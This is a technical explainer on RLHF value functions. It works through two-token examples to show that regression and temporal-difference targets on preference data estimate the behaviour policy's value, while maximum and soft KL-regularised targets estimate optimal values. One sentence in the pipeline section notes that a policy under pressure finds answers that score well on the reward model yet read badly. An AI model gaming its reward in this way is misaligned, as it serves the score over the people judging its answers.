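# Does a value function learned from offline preference data estimate the behaviour policy's value or the optimal value, and why it matters for RLHF

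## Value functions, behaviour policies and preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare complete answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to give answers a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. Many versions also use a value function, which estimates the final score of an answer that is still being written. The estimate has a definite meaning only once we specify which model will finish the answer, because a strong model may recover from a poor opening that a weaker one would make worse.

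A value function fitted to a fixed set of rated answers, written earlier by various models, could estimate either of two values. The value of the *behaviour policy* is how well answers turn out on average when those same models continue writing, and the *optimal value* is how well they turn out under the best possible continuation. Which one the developer gets depends on the training target, the number each prediction is fitted towards. The usual targets are the recorded answer's final score or the value function's own prediction one token later in that answer. Both give the behaviour policy's value, because fitting to them averages over the recorded continuations. Estimating the optimal value requires a target that involves some kind of maximum over possible continuations. The two values are equal only where the models that produced the data already continued as well as possible. If that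 were always the case, RLHF would have little point, since its purpose is to train a model that writes differently from those models.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines one for language models. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_0, y_1, \dots)$ the answer, split into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model emits one at a time. The state at step $t$ is the prefix $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$. Transitions are deterministic, because appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix. The reward is zero until the model emits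 its end-of-sequence token, when it receives a single reward $R(x,y)$ for the whole answer.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each next token, so a language model is a policy. For any policy, three functions describe how well things will go:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y) \mid s\big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y) \mid s, a\big], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

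The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected final reward if $\pi$ continues from the prefix $s$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected final reward if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ generates the rest. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much better the token $a$ is than the policy's average choice at $s$. Appending a token is deterministic, so $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ equals $V^{\pi}$ at the longer prefix, or the reward if $a$ ends the answer. In language generation, one function of prefixes therefore gives all three quantities.

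*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that calculating $V^{\pi}$ exactly requires generating every possible ending, scoring each one, and weighting the scores by the probability that the model would produce that ending. This is infeasible for answers of ordinary length, but the value can be estimated by sampling. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues took partial solutions to mathematics problems, had the model under study finish each of them several times, and used the average final reward as the true value. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this average estimates the probability of a reward of 1. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) sets $R = 1$ for a safe answer, so the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished text will be safe. It writes $V^{q}$ when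 some other policy $q$ finishes the text. Most of the confusion about offline value models starts when someone omits this superscript, which is easy to do.

The optimal values replace a particular policy by the best one:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s), \qquad Q^{*}(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

For text generation, $V^{*}(s)$ is the reward of the best complete answer that begins with $s$, whereas in a game with dice it would still be an average over chance outcomes. Almost any half-written answer has some excellent ending, if only one that admits the mistake and starts again, so $V^{*}$ is probably high for many prefixes from which every existing model would usually fail.

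### What a preference dataset holds

A record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two or more complete answers to it, and a human or automatic judgement, which can be a choice of the better answer, a ranking, or a score for each. The classic example is the dataset behind InstructGPT, the models with which OpenAI established RLHF for general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward-model dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

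Most of the answers in that dataset came from OpenAI's own supervised models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Other datasets draw on a wider range of sources. In UltraFeedback, several models answer each prompt, and every answer has a numerical score. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses UltraFeedback to train the frozen critic in its method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO).

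Whoever wrote the answers, the behaviour policy $\mu$ is the policy that reproduces their habits. With several writers it is a mixture, and a slightly odd one, because the prefix is itself a clue to the writer. If $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th model, then

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_i P(i \mid s)\, V^{\mu_i}(s),$$

where $P(i \mid s)$ is the probability that model $i$ wrote the answer, given that it began with $s$. A prefix in the recognisable style of a weak model therefore has a value under $\mu$ close to what that weak model would achieve from there, even if a stronger model could take it over and do well.

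In such datasets, annotators judge only finished answers. The only evidence about a prefix, meaning the beginning of an answer, is therefore how they judged the recorded answers that start with it. For prefixes longer than a few tokens, there is usually only one such answer.

To get a reward from these judgements, developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference in scores:

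$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, normally read off at the last token of the answer. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

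over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without being detectable from the data. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of constant doesn't affect advantages, because it enters both $Q$ and $V$ and cancels.

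### The standard pipeline and its critic

Textbook RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which contractors wrote for InstructGPT. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on the reward model, using prompts without human labels. For this last stage, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

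The last stage does not maximise the score alone. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and read badly. The objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model from which it started:

$$J_{\eta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y) - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

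In training, the fitted score $r$ replaces $R$. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, and $\eta$ sets the penalty's strength. The reference policy and the behaviour policy serve different purposes and may or may not be the same model. For InstructGPT they were closely related, since supervised models wrote most of the comparison data. Where a dataset's answers come from several unrelated models, $\mu$ may not resemble $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

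With the penalty, there is another optimal value, the *KL-regularised optimal value* $V^{*}_{\eta}(s)$, which is the maximum, over all policies, of the expected reward from the prefix $s$ minus $\eta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. It is at least $V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)$, because a policy that copies the reference incurs no penalty, and at most $V^{*}(s)$, because the penalty only subtracts. It also has an exact formula, which the two-token example below uses. Researchers often write plain $Q^{*}$ and $V^{*}$ for the penalised quantities, as *From $r$ to $Q^{*}$* does (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), so readers can't tell from the symbol alone which optimum is meant.

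The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so PPO can apply the KL penalty token by token. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) subtract $\eta \log \big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$ from the reward at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token. The value model inside PPO therefore predicts the remaining reward minus the remaining penalties.

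That value model is the *critic*. In rough outline, a round of PPO begins with the current policy answering a batch of prompts and the reward model scoring the answers. The critic predicts the return from every prefix of each answer, and the difference between what followed and that prediction estimates the advantage of the token chosen there. The update then makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but the objective stops rewarding changes to any one probability beyond a set limit. Training also refits the critic to the returns of the new answers. The policy, critic, reward model and reference policy make four large models to run at once.

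The critic must be refitted throughout training because it is supposed to estimate $V^{\pi}$ for the current policy, which changes slightly with each update. Lambert notes that a critic's targets normally come from the current policy's own answers, so they change as the policy does. He adds that training value functions on other policies' data is possible in principle but not established practice for language models. In PPO, the critic always lags slightly behind the policy, and small policy steps limit this lag.

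All this takes substantial resources and often works badly. Han and Hu remark that token-level advantages are hard to estimate because they require a value function over prefixes. According to Shan and colleagues, practice has moved towards methods without a critic, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The drawback is that every token in an answer then gets the same credit. A critic trained once on existing preference data would be appealing because it could assign credit to individual tokens without being refitted.

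### Scoring an answer and valuing a prefix

Whether such a critic can work depends on how its two possible inputs, complete answers and prefixes, differ. The reward $R(x,y)$ of a complete answer doesn't depend on the policy, so the same text earns the same reward whichever model wrote it. The value of a prefix does depend on the policy, because the rest of the text that will earn the reward has yet to be written. For offline training, Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the expectation is over future tokens, which in a fixed dataset follow the distribution of the training data. Shan and colleagues call this dependence on the policy a fundamental distinction between reward functions and value functions.

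A reward model can be wrong about texts unlike those in its training set, but the quantity it estimates is fixed, so more labels on such texts would correct it. A value function fitted to $\mu$'s answers and then applied to a new policy $\pi$, however, may estimate $V^{\mu}$ perfectly and still be far from $V^{\pi}$. More answers from $\mu$ will improve the estimate of $V^{\mu}$ without bringing it closer to $V^{\pi}$.

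The distinction between the behaviour policy's value and the optimal value disappears if the whole answer is treated as a single action, because nothing remains to be written after it and $Q(x,y)$ equals $R(x,y)$ for every policy. The reward-modelling stage of RLHF treats answers this way. PPO's critic instead works token by token, so its values depend on the policy that writes the rest of the answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe this mismatch as a contradiction in the classical method.

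An outcome reward model, common in work on mathematical reasoning, predicts after every token whether the final answer will be correct. Its training labels come from a fixed set of finished solutions. Lambert distinguishes such models from value functions partly because they train on these offline labels, while value functions train on targets from the current policy's answers. That is a fair description of practice, but the mathematical difference is smaller. With a reward of 0 or 1, the probability that a recorded solution ends correctly, given its prefix, is the behaviour policy's value $V^{\mu}$ at that prefix, so an outcome reward model is a learned value function for the policy that generated its training data.

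An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model is not a value function, because the usual loss constrains its output only at the last token. Nikulkov trained seven such models on a public set of preference pairs, starting from open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same set. They picked the preferred answer in 84% to 94% of cases when given both answers in full, but in only 48% to 60% when given the first half of each, which is close to chance. Adding loss terms that tie the earlier outputs to the final score raised the half-answer accuracy to between 58% and 89%, depending on the model. However, the test pairs came from the same writers as the training pairs, and the test counted each half-answer as good or bad according to how its original author had finished it. A high score is therefore evidence of a good estimate of $V^{\mu}$, but it does not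 show how well that estimate would serve a policy that finishes its answers differently.

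## What different training targets learn from the same data: a two-token example

For a task with one prompt and two-token answers, we can calculate by hand the value each training target produces. The behaviour policy $\mu$ starts its answer with token A or token B, each half the time. After A, it chooses a good second token with probability 0.1, for a reward of 1, and otherwise a bad one, for a reward of 0. After B, the reward is 0.5 whatever the second token is. A could be the start of an ambitious proof that $\mu$ usually gets wrong, and B the start of a safe but incomplete answer.

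Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 of $\mu$'s answers: 50 begin with A and end well, 450 begin with A and end badly, and 500 begin with B. Their average reward is 0.3. A policy that always wrote A and then the good ending would get a reward of 1, and the data contain 50 such answers. The training target determines whether a value function fitted to these data would assign a higher value to A than to B.

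### Regression and temporal-difference targets

The simplest target is the final reward. Regression minimises the total squared error, which for a prediction $q$ for A is $50(q-1)^2 + 450q^2$. The minimum is at $q = 0.1$. Every recorded answer that begins with B has a reward of 0.5, so the prediction for B is 0.5. In general, the conditional mean minimises expected squared error. Here that mean is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R \mid s,a]$, which is the definition of $Q^\mu(s,a)$. *LiteSearch* (2024) trained a value network for mathematical reasoning this way, sampling solutions from a language model and labelling every step with the correctness of the final answer.

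Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the final reward with the value function's own prediction one token later. The target is

$$r + Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the longer prefix and $a'$ is the token that comes next in the recorded answer. Nothing follows the last token, so there the target is just the reward, and training gives A's good ending a value of 1 and its bad ending a value of 0. For A itself, the target is the value of whichever ending the record contains. That is 1 in 50 cases and 0 in 450, and the squared error is again smallest at the average, 0.1. B again gets 0.5.

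This is the SARSA target, named after state, action, reward, next state, next action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, point out that it gives the value of the policy that produced the dataset, because the squared error averages over the recorded choices of $a'$. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, chose this target because they wanted the behaviour policy's value. Huang and colleagues also take the next token from the data in the loss for DVPO's critic.

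*Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence for the state-value version. The proof covers a linear value function, with linearly independent features for the states in the data, trained by repeated passes over a fixed batch with small steps. From any starting point, the predictions converge to the exact value of the policy implied by the batch's action frequencies. If 60 of the 500 answers beginning with A had happened to end well, the result would be 0.12, even if $\mu$'s true probability were 0.1. Pavse and colleagues treat this difference as an error and correct it by reweighting each update with the ratio of an action's known probability to its estimated frequency in the batch. The corrected estimate is still the value of a particular policy, so it is no closer to the optimal value.

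In many control problems, regression and TD learning disagree on the same finite dataset because different histories can lead to the same state, and TD pools everything that happened after that state. In text, different histories never lead to the same prefix, because each prefix has only one immediate predecessor. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and averaging up the tree one level at a time gives the same number as averaging over all its leaves at once. With a separate entry for every prefix, regression and TD both reach $Q^\mu$ and differ only in how they get there.

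### Targets with a maximum

Q-learning, the classic method for finding optimal values, uses the target

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

For A, the maximum over the two recorded endings is 1, so A gets 1 and B keeps 0.5. These are the optimal values.

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but only a few of them follow any given prefix in the data. A maximum over the whole vocabulary would include the network's value predictions for the rest, and some of those predictions may be far too high. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore restrict the maximum to actions with $\mu(a' \mid s') > 0$, which gives the best value achievable using only actions the behaviour policy might take. If $\mu$ never produced the good ending after A, the restricted value of A would be 0, even though a better model could produce that ending.

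Their method, implicit Q-learning, approximates the restricted maximum without searching for it. It fits the value of a state with a lopsided squared error, which gives weight $\tau$ to cases where the target lies above the prediction and weight $1-\tau$ to cases where it lies below. The minimiser is the target's $\tau$-expectile. For A, it is the number $m$ that solves

$$\tau \cdot 0.1\,(1-m) = (1-\tau)\cdot 0.9\, m.$$

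At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and $m$ is the mean, 0.1. At $\tau = 0.9$, $m$ is 0.5, equal to B's value, and at $\tau = 0.99$ it is about 0.92. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the expectile approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) applied the method to tokens and used the learned values to adjust the behaviour policy's token probabilities.

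An upper expectile can overestimate value when transitions are random, because a high target may come from a lucky transition that no policy could choose. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore take the expectile over actions only and average over transitions. Appending a token is deterministic, but labels can be noisy. Suppose that every ending after A were bad and annotators mistakenly gave 10% of them a reward of 1. The recorded rewards would be the same as before, so a maximum over them would still give A a value of 1, although the correct value would be 0. The mean would also be too high, but only by 0.1.

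### The soft target and its formula

RLHF penalises divergence from a reference policy, so the relevant optimum is usually the KL-regularised one. It lies between the two results above, and for text it has a closed form. With $\mu$ as the reference policy,

$$Q^*_\eta(s,a) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{R/\eta} \mid s,a\big], \qquad V^*_\eta(s) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{R/\eta} \mid s\big].$$

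The penalty for choosing $a$ itself counts towards $V^*_\eta(s)$ but not $Q^*_\eta(s,a)$. The right-hand sides contain only endings from the behaviour policy $\mu$, so the optimal value under the penalty is a kind of average over data from $\mu$. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this result, which it credits to earlier work, to steer a frozen language model.

The proof starts with a single choice. Let $q(a)$ be the value of each option, and define

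$$Z = \sum_a \mu(a)\,e^{q(a)/\eta}, \qquad p^*(a) = \frac{\mu(a)\,e^{q(a)/\eta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $q(a) = \eta \ln \frac{p^*(a)}{\mu(a)} + \eta \ln Z$. For any distribution $p$ over the options, substituting this into the penalised value yields

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \mu) = \eta \ln Z - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $p = p^*$, and its penalised value is $\eta \ln Z$. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives this argument for a single step.

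The rest is a recursion from the end of the answer. A finished answer is worth its reward, $V^*_\eta = R$. One token earlier, each option is worth the value of the prefix it leads to, so the single-choice result gives

$$V^*_\eta(s) = \eta \ln \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{V^*_\eta(s,a)/\eta},$$

where $(s,a)$ is the prefix $s$ with $a$ appended. Dividing by $\eta$ and exponentiating both sides gives

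$$e^{V^*_\eta(s)/\eta} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{V^*_\eta(s,a)/\eta}.$$

The quantity $e^{V^*_\eta/\eta}$ at a prefix is thus the $\mu$-average of the same quantity one token later. Repeating this step until every answer is finished gives $e^{V^*_\eta(s)/\eta} = \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{R/\eta} \mid s]$, which is the formula for $V^*_\eta$. The formula for $Q^*_\eta$ follows because $Q^*_\eta(s,a)$ is $V^*_\eta$ at the prefix $s$ followed by $a$.

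The last step requires deterministic transitions. If the next state were random given the token, the token's value would be the average of $V^*_\eta$ over the possible next states, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. For example, if chance rather than the policy decided how A ended, no policy could improve on $\mu$'s 10%. A would then be worth 0.1 at every $\eta$, but the formula would give a higher value.

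With $\eta = 0.1$, the example gives

$$Q^*_\eta(\mathrm{A}) = 0.1 \ln\big(0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9\big) \approx 0.77,$$

while B stays at 0.5, because its reward never varies. The 0.77 is easy to interpret. After A, the best policy almost always writes the good ending and earns 1. Making a 10% event nearly certain has a divergence of about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and at a price of 0.1 per unit this costs 0.23.

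### What the difference does to a policy

We can use a value function to adjust $\mu$'s probabilities during generation by sampling each token with probability proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$. If $Q = Q^*_\eta$, this rule is the $p^*$ of the proof and therefore the optimal policy for the penalised objective, whereas it is a heuristic if $Q = Q^\mu$.

At $\eta = 0.1$, steering by $Q^\mu$ multiplies A's probability by $e^{1}$ and B's by $e^{5}$, so the policy picks A only 1.8% of the time, for an expected reward of about 0.51. Steering by the soft optimal value picks A about 94% of the time, for an expected reward of about 0.97. The policies differ only at the first token, because at the second both value functions equal the reward. After A, both policies write the good ending more than 99.9% of the time. Subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.44 for steering by $Q^\mu$ and 0.71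 for the optimum. The original policy $\mu$ scores 0.30 and has no KL penalty, so steering by $Q^\mu$ improves on it but achieves only about a third of the possible gain.

This result depends on the penalty. To find where A and B tie, set $\eta \ln(0.1\,e^{1/\eta} + 0.9) = 0.5$ and write $u = e^{0.5/\eta}$. The equation becomes $u^2 - 10u + 9 = 0$, with solutions $u = 9$ and $u = 1$. No finite penalty corresponds to $u = 1$, so the tie is at

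$$\eta = \frac{0.5}{\ln 9} \approx 0.23.$$

Below this value A is the better first token, and above it B is.

| $\eta$ | Soft optimal value of A (B is always 0.5) | Probability of A, optimal policy | Probability of A, steering by $Q^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 94% | 1.8% |
| 0.228 | 0.50 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 38% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 42% | 40% |

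Under a strong penalty, $Q^\mu$ ranks the two tokens correctly and the two policies become nearly the same, because a policy that must stay close to $\mu$ finishes its answers much as $\mu$ does. For large $\eta$, the soft value is roughly the mean reward plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\eta$. The gap between the two values is therefore mostly a bonus for variable outcomes, which shrinks as the penalty grows.

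The reversal also needs rewards with more than two levels. If B earned 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, instead of a steady 0.5, $Q^\mu$ would not change, but at $\eta = 0.1$ the soft value of B would rise to 0.93, above A's 0.77. When all rewards are 0 or 1 and $\mu$ succeeds with probability $p$, the soft value is $\eta \ln(1 + p(e^{1/\eta} - 1))$, which increases with $p$, so both value functions rank tokens identically at every $\eta$. The probabilities still differ, because in this variant the optimal policy picks A 17% of the time, while steering by $Q^\mu$ picks it 1.8% of the time. Estimating $Q^\mu$ therefore does less harm in a value model for mathematics problems with right or wrong answers than in one for chat, where scores can take more than two values.

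### Estimating the soft value from records

The soft value also has its own regression loss. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, minimise the average over recorded targets $z$ of

$$e^{(z-h)/\eta} - \frac{z-h}{\eta} - 1$$

with respect to the prediction $h$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{h/\eta} = \mathbb{E}[e^{z/\eta}]$, so the minimiser is $\eta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{z/\eta}]$. It falls steadily as $\eta$ grows, from the largest possible target at $\eta = 0$ to the mean as $\eta$ goes to infinity, where the loss behaves like a squared error. The maximum target and ordinary regression are thus the two ends of one scale.

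Small values of $\eta$ need more data, because the average of $e^{R/\eta}$ depends heavily on rare successes. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate the soft value of each prompt by sampling eight answers from the reference policy and putting them into the formula. They note that the logarithm biases the estimate, and prove that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the reference policy has some minimum chance of success. In the two-token example, eight continuations of A contain no good ending 43% of the time, which makes the estimate 0. At $\eta = 0.1$ the average estimate is 0.47, below B's value, although the true value is 0.77. At $\eta = 0.5$ the average estimate is 0.21 and the true value is 0.25. Brantley and colleagues use $\eta = 0.5$ for this stage because it gives smoother estimates, and they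 use a much weaker penalty when they train the policy.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, finds a related weakness in a more general setting. A plug-in estimator, which treats frequencies in the data as true probabilities, can fail on data from the reference policy when the penalty is weak and many actions are rare. A pessimistic estimator, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty, avoids this failure.

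The formula also requires that the endings come from the reference policy. Preference data often come from other models, and averaging over their endings gives the optimum for a policy penalised for diverging from those models. If the reference policy produced the good ending after A 1% of the time, the soft value of A at $\eta = 0.1$ would be about 0.54 instead of 0.77. Weighting each recorded ending by the ratio of its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to its probability under $\mu$ would correct this, but the developer would need to know both probabilities.

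### Several writers

A strong and a weak model, writing 500 answers each, could have produced the same 1,000 answers. The strong model begins with A 10% of the time and always ends those answers well, while the weak model begins with A 90% of the time and always ends them badly. Both earn 0.5 after B. The pooled data contain 50 good answers beginning with A, 450 bad ones, and 500 beginning with B, so every target above gives the same results as before.

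The value of A is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one, and regression on the pooled data gives 0.1. As in the formula for the value of a mixture, regression weights each model's value by the probability that an answer beginning with A came from that model. The strong model supplied half the data, but its weight at A is only 10% because it rarely begins with A.

TD learning gives the same result. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) treats a mixed dataset as coming from one behaviour policy whose choices may depend on the whole history. In text, the prefix already contains that history, so this adds no complication. The maximum target instead gives A a value of 1, because the data include the strong model's good ending. Training a new policy on the pooled $Q^\mu$ would teach it to avoid A, even if it started as a copy of the strong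 model, which never fails after A.

### Labels of plus and minus one

Huang and colleagues also tried training DVPO's critic on pairs of answers without numerical scores, with a final reward of $+1$ for the chosen answer and $-1$ for the rejected one, and report results comparable to those from scores. The regression target is then the average label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label} \mid s] = P(\text{chosen} \mid s) - P(\text{rejected} \mid s) = 2P(\text{chosen} \mid s) - 1.$$

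This number depends on how $\mu$ finishes the answer, as before, and also on what the annotator compared it with. Suppose annotators always choose the answer with the higher reward and toss a coin for ties. The same answers from $\mu$ then have different values depending on which answers they are compared with.

| Rival answer | Fitted value of A | Fitted value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer from $\mu$ | −0.4 | +0.4 |
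| Always worth 0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Always worth 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Against the strong rival, A ranks above B because only an answer that begins with A can win, even though $\mu$ and the quality of its answers haven't changed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for Bradley-Terry models. When annotators judge by criteria that the data don't record, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives, so it depends on what those alternatives are.

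The dependence on rivals is fairly harmless for complete answers, because if all answers face the same mix of rivals, a better answer wins at least as often as a worse one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained as classifiers generally picked better answers from a set of candidates than Bradley-Terry models did. But a prefix's value is an average over several endings. Converting rewards to win probabilities stretches some differences in quality and shrinks others, so it can reverse the order of two averages while preserving the order of the answers themselves. Good results at ranking complete answers therefore don't show that the critic ranks prefixes correctly.

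### When almost every prefix occurs once

The example has 500 answers that begin with A, but most long prefixes in real preference data occur only once. Even if a model chose each token from only two equally likely options, two of its answers to the same prompt would share their first ten tokens less than one time in a thousand.

For a prefix that occurs once, all the targets agree, because the mean, the maximum and the soft average of a single number are that number. A lookup table would record 1 if the prefix's answer went well and 0 if it went badly. With such prefixes, the targets differ only when the value function shares information between them, as a neural network does by giving similar outputs for inputs that it represents similarly. The 500 answers beginning with A could instead come from 500 different prompts, each with its own ambitious opening. A network trained with squared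 error would then predict about 0.1 for all of them if its features don't distinguish the openings that will succeed from those that will fail. A network that memorises its training set would predict 1 for 50 of them and 0 for the rest. These predictions record how particular answers turned out and are a poor estimate of $Q^\mu$.

The convergence theorem of Pavse and colleagues requires linearly independent features for the states in the data, so each of these openings could still have its own value. The theorem doesn't determine how a network will average over similar openings. Kostrikov and colleagues state that implicit Q-learning relies on generalisation to estimate the value of the best available action. Which continuations count as available from a given prefix therefore depends on what the network represents as similar.

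This problem affects the maximum and soft targets more than the mean. Suppose all 50 successes came from easy prompts, and the network's features don't separate easy prompts from hard ones. Training with squared error gives every opening a value of 0.1, which is at least right on average. An upper expectile or a soft target raises the value of hard prompts based on endings that only easy prompts allow. This is the lucky-transition problem again, because the choice of token can't change the prompt's difficulty, just as it couldn't change the coin's outcome.

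## Learning from logged data: one step of improvement or many

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of another policy's behaviour, without letting the new policy try anything out during training. Most of this research uses games and simulated robots, where researchers can run the trained policy and measure its performance. Targets that take the maximum over actions often fail on such records. Many researchers therefore estimate $Q^\mu$ and use it to improve the policy once, which is called one-step improvement, even though they want a policy much better than $\mu$. The alternative is to re-estimate the value for the improved policy, improve again, and repeat, which can in principle reach the optimal value.

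### How unseen actions spoil a maximum

The Q-learning target takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, including actions that the data don't contain. A network can only estimate the values of those actions by extrapolating from actions it has seen. Even if its predictions are right on average, their maximum will be too high, because taking the maximum favours predictions that are too high. Suppose 100 tokens never follow a certain prefix in the data, each is really worth 0.3, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 predictions will then be about 0.55 on average. With 10,000 such tokens, it will be about 0.69.

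A learner that could act would try the overrated action, get a lower reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that an offline learner never gets this correction. Temporal-difference learning then spreads the error through bootstrapping, which means using a model's own predictions as targets. The inflated value of one prefix becomes the target for the prefix one token shorter, and so on back to the prompt.

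The error can even grow without limit. Gulcehre and colleagues construct a small example in which the best action in the starting state earns 1 and ends the episode. The data contain this action and a worthless detour to a second state and then a third, but no action taken in the third. The network's inputs make its value for the third state a fixed multiple of its value for the second, say 1.2 times. Without discounting, the target for the second state is therefore 1.2 times that state's current value. If that value starts out positive, every update raises both it and the target, and the detour eventually looks better than the reward of 1. The example proves that Q-learning can diverge on data that include the best behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

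The SARSA target avoids this problem because it uses the value of the next recorded action, so training never relies on a prediction for an unseen action. One-step improvement still compares actions at the end and may pick an overrated one. But that mistake affects only that choice, because no later training uses the overestimated value as a target.

### What the behaviour policy's advantages add up to

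Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected final reward of a policy $\pi$, without a KL penalty. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, relates any two policies through the advantages of one of them:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For text, the advantage $A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$ is the value $V^\mu$ of the prefix that includes token $a_t$ minus the value of the prefix before it. At the last token, the reward $R(x,y)$ replaces the first of these values. When we sum the advantages over an answer, all terms cancel except $R(x,y) - V^\mu(x)$. Averaging this difference over answers sampled from $\pi$ proves the lemma.

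In the two-token example, $V^\mu$ is 0.3 at the prompt and 0.1 after A. For a policy that always writes A and then the good ending, the first token has an advantage of $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ and the second has $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. They sum to 0.7, which equals $1 - 0.3$. But a learner that compares first tokens only by their immediate advantages gives A $-0.2$ and B $+0.2$, so it avoids A. The gain of 0.9 comes at the second token, and $\mu$ writes the good ending after A too rarely for $Q^\mu(\mathrm{A})$ to reflect it.

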